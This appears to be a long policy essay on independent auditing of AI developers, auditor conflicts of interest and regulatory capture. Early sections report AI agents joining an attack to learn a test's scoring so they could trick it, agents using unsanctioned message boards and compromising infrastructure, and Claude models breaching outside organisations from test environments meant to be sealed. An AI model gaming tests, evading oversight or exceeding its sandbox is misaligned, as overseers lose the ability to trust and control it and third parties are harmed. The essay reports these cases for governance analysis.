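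The agreement with OpenAI limited the team to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the questions this excluded, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13. The team couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the incident because OpenAI had cut off access to it. To read the transcripts, the team relied heavily on another OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident.

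The findings look solid within these limits. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could trick it. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. But an auditor of OpenAI's risk management would have started with the questions that the agreement excluded. OpenAI addressed safeguards and prevention in its own report, which METR and Redwood did not see before publication and did not verify.

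OpenAI may have had good reasons to protect secrets about an unreleased model, but Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, finds this argument weak because outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose owners also care about intellectual property. METR had proposed a broader approach in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out how training and deployment had produced the behaviour.

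### Embedded evaluators

A team that visits for six days relies on the company to tell it which records matter. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers instead bring in outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators could then watch training, talk to staff and follow a problem as it developed. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

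The contracts were harder to agree on. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over publication, because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek the right to approve whole reports.

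Anthropic then gave METR terms close to those Amodei had described. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16.

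| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and practices | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and model behaviour | Anthropic pays; access and reporting still unsettled at the announcement |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
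| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
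| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Anthropic's choice of Faculty fits badly with its own standards. Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent of the developer, with no shares in it or funding from it, for instance, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess.

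OpenAI's evaluators are well qualified, and thezvi is glad that the company invited them voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. It presents the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord that it and other developers made with the White House in September.

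An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also makes it harder for Apollo to publish what staff volunteer.

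Employees also have a reason to be careful when dealing with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

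METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest so far to what Amodei proposed, while OpenAI's agreements are more like a set of separate research projects. Both are too recent to show how either company would react to a seriously damaging finding.

### When a test harms outsiders

Evaluators can also make mistakes that hurt people outside the company. During cybersecurity tests that the contractor Irregular ran in 2026, models reached the systems of outside companies. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models reached real organisations over the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) dates the first of these misconfigured evaluations to April. Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July.

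Hiring an outside specialist did not prevent the configuration errors, whoever made them. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no say in the contract. Evaluators of dangerous abilities often need models with few safeguards, so their own controls deserve the same scrutiny as the developer's, including whether anyone else confirms that a test environment is sealed. METR, which is now investigating the Anthropic incidents, disclosed smaller security problems of its own in August. Attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

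### Ratings from public information

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, both nonprofits, rate companies mainly on public information, which avoids most negotiations over access. SaferAI rates how companies manage risk, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades their safety practices more broadly. The raters choose which companies to include, and a company can't veto a bad grade or retaliate by withdrawing access. They can also compare a cooperative developer with one that would never give METR access.

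Raters who rely on public documents see a company's promises much better than its conduct, so a developer that published an excellent framework and ignored it could score well. Such a rating would not have revealed Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure, which came to light in confidential correspondence. A rating can still show that a framework is missing or vague, which is useful to know before anyone pays for an audit against it.

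### Which of these were audits

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment supplements a company's internal work. METR's reviews partly support this, since METR built on Anthropic's tests and documents, which it could hardly have produced itself in a few weeks. But a review would also count as a supplement if the company picked the one question an outsider may look into, as OpenAI largely did after the Hugging Face incident. The company can then leave unchecked any internal work it would rather not have checked.

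Much of the outside work only tested a model. Examples include METR's evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and Irregular's tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make the results of such tests informative outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The gpt-oss review and Transluce's assignment concern the quality of a developer's tests, which is somewhat closer to reviewing its risk management. The attacks on monitoring systems each tested one internal control.

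METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports come closest to an audit of risk management. The reviewers saw confidential evidence, questioned the company's reasoning and published a conclusion about whether the risk was low. In substance, these were limited adequacy assessments, covering one kind of risk in models that were already in use. Brundage and colleagues place such work by METR at the lowest of their four assurance levels. The Frontier Risk Report covered more companies but also only one kind of risk. The Hugging Face investigation was a good inquiry into what some AI agents did, but its terms kept it from being an audit of OpenAI.

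None of these reviews was a full compliance audit. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had reported a breach of the framework related to sabotage risks, and Anthropic said no, but asking management is a much weaker check than searching the records. METR's current access might allow such a search because it covers the company's practices.

Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote audits of whole companies. Patricia Paskov is its director of standards. The lack of standards has been the biggest gap in these reviews. METR and the developers have had to negotiate scope, access and publication rights from scratch nearly every time, and the developer could always withdraw.

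## Auditor independence and how it fails

A developer that can end a review at any time has power over the reviewer, even if it never does so. An auditor is independent in fact if neither that power nor any interest other than accuracy affects its conclusions. An auditor is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would expect it to judge impartially. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a test of independence in appearance for accountants in 2000.

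Readers can't observe an auditor's motives. An auditor who owns shares in a client might still be fair, and one with no visible ties might be hoping for a job there. Independence rules therefore deal mostly with appearances. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) complain that American accountants answered many of their profession's crises with cosmetic changes of this kind. They also point out that companies already have internal auditors, so an outside auditor who isn't independent serves no purpose.

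### Six threats

The best-known threat is the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The American accountants' code of ethics says members should be free of conflicts of interest. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that auditors are nonetheless hired and paid by the organisations they audit, which can also fire them. A company can look for a lenient auditor from the start or replace a strict one later. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some auditors also bid low to win a client and count on later work to make the relationship profitable, so they can't afford to lose the client. These incentives can work even if nobody asks for a favourable report. However, Moore and colleagues concede that they have only indirect evidence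 that clients' power to hire and fire makes audits worse.

A client is worth more to an auditor that also sells it advice. By 1999, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. The auditor may also end up judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps an AI developer design its safety controls and then assesses them. (Her company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may provide it.) Accounting firms argued that consulting taught them things about a client that improved their audits. Studies of whether high consulting fees biased audits had conflicting results.

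Familiarity can bias an auditor even when no extra money is involved. People favour members of their own group even when the group is based on something trivial, and Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors' decisions got worse the longer they had worked with a client. This is a risk for embedded evaluators. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, which should give them much better evidence than a short visit would, but over several months they could also come to see its staff as colleagues.

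Some auditors hope the client will hire them. They don't want to offend a future employer, and they may already think of themselves as part of the company. Moore and colleagues found that auditors at all levels often took jobs with clients.

An auditor who owns shares in a client loses money if a critical report lowers the share price. Accountants' rules plainly forbid such holdings, but Bazerman and Lowenstein's *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* describes how partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly held investments in companies the firm audited. Few brought their portfolios into compliance even after being warned that regulators would be looking closely.

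The last threat is dependence on the company for access. Refusing fees makes an auditor more independent but does not remove this threat. METR, for instance, still needs companies to share their files. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. An evaluator might soften a criticism for an honourable reason, such as keeping the access it needs to catch a worse problem later.

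### When a lenient report pays

For an auditor who cares only about money, a lenient report pays when:

**added chance of losing the client × future fees > chance of detection × penalty**

The left side is the expected cost of honesty. It counts only the extra risk of losing the client that a critical report creates, since clients sometimes leave anyway. Strictly, "future fees" should be future profits, including those from selling advice. The right side is the expected cost of leniency. The penalty includes fines, lawsuits, a lost licence and the loss of other clients.

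In an example with invented numbers, an auditor expects $10 million in future fees from a developer and thinks an honest, critical report would raise the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points. That report would cost the auditor $3 million on average. A lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $40 million, so it would cost $2 million on average, $1 million less than the honest report.

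| Change to the invented example | Cost of honesty | Cost of leniency | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $3 million | $2 million | Leniency |
| A critical report adds only 10 points to the chance of losing the client | $1 million | $2 million | Honesty |
| The auditor also expects $10 million from selling advice | $6 million | $2 million | Leniency |
| The chance of detection rises to 10% | $3 million | $4 million | Honesty |
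| The penalty rises to $80 million | $3 million | $4 million | Honesty |
| The auditor has only $20 million to lose | $3 million | $1 million | Leniency |

Doubling the penalty has the same effect here as doubling the chance of detection. In practice, penalties are limited because an auditor can't lose more than it has. The auditor with only $20 million to lose would be honest only if the chance of detection were above 15%, however large the official fine. The 15% threshold also applies to the auditor who sells advice and faces the original $40 million penalty. A small AI evaluator probably has little money to lose, although its staff may care a great deal about their reputations.

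The calculation can also differ between a firm and the partner who runs the audit. A large firm can survive losing one client, but the partner's career may depend on that account, and the partner may have retired before anyone discovers the problem. Moore and colleagues add that people choosing between a certain loss now and a possible larger loss later tend to risk the larger one. Some auditors will therefore be lenient even when the formula favours honesty.

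### Bias that auditors don't notice

The formula assumes that auditors know when they are being lenient. Moore and colleagues think that they usually don't, and that deliberate corruption is the exception. People with a stake in a conclusion, including professionals, tend to focus on evidence that supports it and to be more critical of evidence against it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that being affiliated with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants' public statements were consistent with their private judgements, which suggests that they believed what they said.

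The way auditors work can make this worse, because people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor mostly approves or rejects what the client has written. In METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, Anthropic likewise made the argument and METR said whether it agreed.

Small concessions can also grow. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean admitting the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it, and by the fourth the auditor and client are covering up the violation together. Moore and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis about how auditors came to approve Enron's accounts. Something similar could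 happen in AI if a reviewer accepts a weak safety argument for one model and the developer reuses it for a more capable one.

If most bias is unconscious, heavier penalties will achieve less than the formula implies. Auditors who believe their own lenient reports think there is nothing to detect, so they see almost no chance of punishment, and tripling the fine would do little to change their behavior. Removing the conflict of interest works better because it affects both sincere and dishonest auditors.

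Penalties still deter deliberate fraud, and they give a firm that has to pay for its auditors' honest mistakes a reason to have a second team check their work. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that people think more self-critically when they answer to respected experts whose views they can't guess. The threat of a distant lawsuit doesn't have this effect, and answering to a client who wants good news has nearly the opposite effect.

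Unconscious bias also makes it hard to show that a particular audit went wrong. When the SEC held hearings in 2000, accounting firms pointed out that nobody had found an audit tainted by consulting work. But a biased auditor who means well won't write an incriminating email, so the lack of one is weak evidence of independence. It is hard to know how much bias is unconscious, though, and the accounting scandals included some deliberate deception.

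### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state requires industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed new certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

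Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a process called back-checking. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least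 accurate quarter got 35,000.

Back-checks at plants under the old system found that about 29% of auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

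Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The new system therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the difference in averages came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had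 good reasons to think those readings were real. The effect on pollution is therefore less certain than the effect on reports.

Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the assigned plants when the accuracy bonus began, but not at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, although the comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and still invent readings. A reputation for leniency would still help auditors find clients if back-checks were introduced without random assignment. A government that copied only the central fund couldn't count on the same results.

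Some of the conditions of the Gujarat experiment don't exist in AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant against a legal limit. An AI auditor's tests can often be repeated too, but there is no instrument for checking an opinion that the risk of sabotage is "very low". Random assignment also needs plenty of qualified auditors. The experiment used firms from a pool of 42 in the first year and 34 in the second, far more than could assess a frontier developer today. The regulator in Gujarat could also have a plant's electricity cut off, which gave the plants a reason to care about the reports.

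Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, so the experiment is weaker evidence about sincere auditors. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing back-checks might eventually start colluding with auditors. Still, the threat of losing certification had not kept reports honest under the old system, while changing how auditors were paid and regularly checking their work made many of the same firms more honest within months. This is a good reason to expect auditors' incentives to matter in AI too, though not to expect the same 80% improvement.

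### Who pays for bond ratings

A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the issuer, usually a company, is to repay its lenders. Of the two main American agencies, Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

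When only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

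The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, and it looks more like many close judgments decided in the client's favor than like invented data. It may not even have been bias, since S&P may have raised some ratings because issuers gave it good news that it couldn't have learned otherwise. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that an agency gets better private information when it has a contract with the issuer. In that study, higher ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits, and after the switch these agencies became better at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors.

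Both explanations could be true, since the clients who pay the most may also share the most information. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) gives some support to the worry about bias. It found that after Moody's later became a publicly traded company, its ratings became more favourable to issuers than S&P's, especially for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. It found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. The study concerns pressure from shareholders rather than who pays, but it shows that ratings can become more generous without becoming more accurate.

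An AI developer can share secrets with an auditor it doesn't pay, as Anthropic has with METR. The argument for issuer payment is still a serious one, because auditors of AI companies need private information even more than rating agencies do. But a contract or a law can give auditors that information without the developer paying them.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and reputation

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron, an American energy company, and also sold it consulting services. The big firms earned most of their profits from consulting and other non-audit work at the time, so a client like Enron was worth much more than its audit fee. Employees also moved between Andersen and Enron.

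The relationship was so close that Andersen's lead partner on the account, David Duncan, wrote a letter to the SEC that went out under the name of Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay. The letter argued that Andersen should be allowed to keep doing both jobs. Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to professional standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations about Enron. Enron collapsed in 2001 after correcting its accounts, which had overstated profits by $650 million. Several threats to independence were present at once, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most.

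The usual reply is that auditors protect their reputations. If nobody trusts an auditor, its signature is worthless, so one lenient report can put its whole business at risk. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* supports this for bond ratings with an economic model in which reputation keeps ratings sound. The paper attributes distorted ratings more to regulators' reliance on them than to who pays for them. In accounting, *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) responds to a critic, Nelson, who, by the paper's account, wanted people to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it.

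Andersen did not survive the Enron scandal, which shows how severe the penalty for losing a reputation can be, but that risk did not prevent the failure. Another Andersen client, Waste Management, had earlier overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide accurate figures from the public. After Enron's fall, WorldCom, also an Andersen client, reduced its reported profits by $9 billion.

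Famous scandals are a biased sample, however, because nobody hears about the audits in which a worried partner refused to sign. The other cases are fairer tests. S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay, despite its reputation, although the rise may have reflected better information rather than leniency. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but false reports were still common. Because the plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency was valuable too.

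Reputation keeps auditors honest only if the people who rely on an audit discover its mistakes and can penalize the auditor for them. Investors often discover mistakes eventually, when a company whose accounts looked healthy runs out of money. A lenient opinion about the risk of a rare AI catastrophe might go uncorrected for decades because the catastrophe hasn't happened. Reputation also matters less when a company needs an audit only to satisfy a legal requirement, since any auditor whose signature is accepted will do. The SEC's record suggests that regulators may not be quick to help. In 1978 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose any non-audit services from their auditors that cost at least 3% of the audit fees, but it dropped the rule in 1982.

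### A small market of AI auditors

AI auditors have very few possible clients, as the short list of companies with safety frameworks shows. An auditor with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and would have hardly anyone to replace that client. It would therefore give more weight to the left side of the leniency formula than a large accounting firm would. An evaluator that charges no fees has the same problem with access, because falling out with one developer might cut it off from a large share of the most advanced models.

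The shortage of qualified auditors also partly helps them stay independent. A developer that fell out with METR would struggle to find an equally experienced replacement, and journalists would probably ask why METR had left. Both make a developer less likely to drop an auditor over a disagreement. But this advantage disappears if the developer can use a less demanding firm instead. Desai points out that the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't define who may conduct its independent assessments or how they should handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

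A small field also has trouble supervising itself. Staff from three of OpenAI's four new evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) had helped write the auditing plan by Brundage and colleagues. It makes sense for experienced people to help write the standards. But a body set up to check auditors would have to recruit from much the same group, and its staff might have to judge former colleagues or future employers.

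For many people who can assess frontier models, the main alternative to auditing is a job at an AI company. They may have worked for a developer before, hope to do so later, or still own shares from an earlier job. There seem to be no published figures on how common these ties are among AI auditors, so we don't know how serious the problem is. Shares in the audited company are the clearest conflict of interest, because a damaging report could lower their value. An auditor with shares in a rival may gain from being too harsh.

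An auditor's past employment at an AI company is harder to judge, because a former employee may be loyal to old colleagues but may also know where the records are and which assurances to doubt. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI, now criticizes the limits it puts on outside access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. A long waiting period would exclude some of the few people who can do the work.

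AI auditors may also depend on their clients' products, as METR and Redwood did when they used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. Accountants can usually examine a client's books without relying on the client's software to flag suspicious entries. AI auditors could compare results from several developers' models and read a sample of the records themselves, but they would still need a developer's permission to process its most sensitive records with a rival's model.

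## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

A government authority could remove some of these conflicts by assigning AI auditors to companies and repeating part of their work, as the Gujarat experiment did. But government officials can also serve the companies they supervise. An industry captures its regulator when it steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars disagree about how this happens, and therefore about what evidence to look for.

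### Why a small industry can beat the public

The best-known account of regulatory capture is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though the idea has become closely identified with him.

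Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer protection from new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. One of his examples was the American quotas on oil imports, which cost the country $5 billion a year or more, or roughly $25 for each of the about 200 million Americans at the time. Learning about the quotas and campaigning against them would have taken most people more than $25 worth of time. An oil company had far more at stake, so it could afford lobbyists and campaign contributions. A politician who refused such favours to ten large industries would make determined enemies of all ten and win few votes.

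Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were higher where farmers had many trucks and where long rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to railways. They were also higher where the roads were good, which would be expected if officials simply wanted to protect the roads. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and lawyers, gave weaker results. He acknowledged that more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

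The article's most famous line is therefore stronger than its evidence supports. ProMarket, the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, has published the same criticism. Stigler's data also don't support the common assumption that capture always favours the largest firms. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

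### What officials can hide

Stigler explained why politicians grant favours. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) instead examines how an agency's staff can offer a company their silence about what they have learned. The paper presents a mathematical model with a company, an agency and Congress. The company knows how cheaply it can do its work. The agency sometimes finds out, and Congress depends on the agency to tell it. If the agency has proof, it can show Congress or pretend to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

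In a simplified example with invented numbers, the government pays a company $100 million to run a water system. That would just cover an inefficient company's costs, but this company needs only $88 million. If Congress knew this, it would pay only $88 million, so hiding it is worth $12 million to the company.

The company would share some of that money with officials who kept quiet, but doing so is wasteful. A cash bribe could send people to prison, and officials may value a favour at much less than it costs. Suppose the company has to spend $4 to give officials something worth $1 to them. Its $12 million gain can then buy them at most $3 million worth of benefits. Honest reporting must therefore be worth at least $3 million more to the officials than claiming to have found nothing:

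**reward for honesty ≥ company's gain from concealment ÷ cost of giving officials $1 of benefit**

| Change to the invented example | Gain from concealment | Cost of giving officials $1 | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $12 million | $4 | $3 million |
| The government takes back a third of the company's savings | $8 million | $4 | $2 million |
| Stricter rules make favours riskier | $12 million | $6 | $2 million |
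| Jobs and friendships make favours cheap | $12 million | $2 | $6 million |

In the model, the reward is income from Congress. Because this is expensive, Congress also reduces the company's gain from concealment by letting it keep less of its cost savings. The company then has less reason to cut costs. The threat of collusion therefore costs the public money even if no official ever accepts a favour. This makes capture harder to recognise, because a regulator with no record of misconduct may be working under inefficient rules that Congress adopted to keep it honest.

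Laffont and Tirole list favours that are more common than bribes, including future jobs, friendly relationships and a company refraining from criticising the agency in public. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a company may even prefer job offers to secret payments, because openly hiring a lenient official shows other officials that leniency is rewarded.

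Other interest groups don't necessarily offset the company's influence. In one version of the model, the company's production pollutes the neighbourhood. When Congress knows less about the company's costs, it orders less production, so the neighbours also gain from concealment and their influence adds to the company's. Consumers who want more production have no influence in the model, because they would gain from the truth and groups can only pay the agency to withhold information.

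The model assumes that Congress faithfully serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. But the basic calculation also applies to AI. An authority might discover that an AI system is more dangerous than its developer claimed, and the developer's gain from concealment would be whatever it earned by releasing the system on time.

### Capture through culture and paperwork

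Officials may side with an industry without receiving anything for it. The legal scholar James Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), that officials are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they consider part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. An AI official who used to train models might see a developer's researchers as colleagues, hesitate to contradict a famous scientist, or want to avoid a quarrel with a friend.

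Kwak's main case is American banking before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, spent years freeing them from restrictions and blocking states' attempts to rein them in. According to ProMarket's account of Kwak's argument, banks seem to have won over such agencies partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. Proving that this was capture is hard, because officials may have reached the same view on their own. Kwak (2013) wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that telling cultural capture from plain ideology was the hard part of his paper.

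An industry can also overwhelm its regulator with information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blames Congress and the courts for not making participants filter what they submit to American agencies. Participants have reason to send too much. In a shorter version, Wagner (2011) notes that some of the rules that cause this excess were meant to open decisions to public view. But the decisions become so complicated that only well-informed insiders can follow them.

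Suppose a developer gives an AI authority 20,000 pages about a new model, with an alarming test result on page 14,000. Four specialists who each read 100 pages a day would need ten weeks to finish. By then the next model might be nearly ready, and a small charity that wanted to comment would probably have given up. The developer could truthfully say it had disclosed everything, yet the officials may never find the test result. This differs from Laffont and Tirole's model, in which officials hide what they know.

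### Carpenter and Moss's test

These accounts describe ways in which capture could happen. To show that it did happen, Carpenter and Moss require a claim to include:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong
2. evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. evidence that the industry intended the shift and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

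The shift also has to be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision isn't enough.

The first requirement, defining the public interest, is difficult in AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and heard 14 different goals for regulation. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews wanted to prevent harm, and some also mentioned goals such as innovation or competitiveness. Relaxing a testing rule might work against preventing harm but serve those other goals. Carpenter and Moss leave the definition of the public interest to those who allege capture, but ask them to state and defend it.

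The third requirement is the strictest, because neither a motive nor a benefit is enough. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly see things the railways' way and could shield them from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss point out that this letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture, proves only that an interested observer expected it, not that the commission behaved as he predicted.

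Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business, comes closest of any American case to passing their test. According to Stigler, the board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, Carpenter and Moss find proof of the industry's intent and action elusive. They accept that such a strict test may miss some real capture, but believe that false accusations are currently the more common mistake. Wei and colleagues use a less strict test, which requires a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence but does not list intent as a separate condition.

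Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule costs $30 million a year and prevents $100 million of harm. If companies get it weakened so that it prevents only $60 million of harm at the same cost, the public loses $40 million but is still $30 million better off than with no rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If the weakened rule prevented only $20 million of harm, it would cost more than it was worth, which would be strong capture. The public would then be better off if the government repealed or completely replaced the rule.

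Stigler mostly worried about rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and think most of the recent complaints about capture concern this kind. Critics have accused AI developers of both.

### Explanations that resemble capture

Suppose an AI authority proposes that outside evaluators repeat a developer's tests before each release, then drops the idea after meeting the developers. Capture is only one possible explanation.

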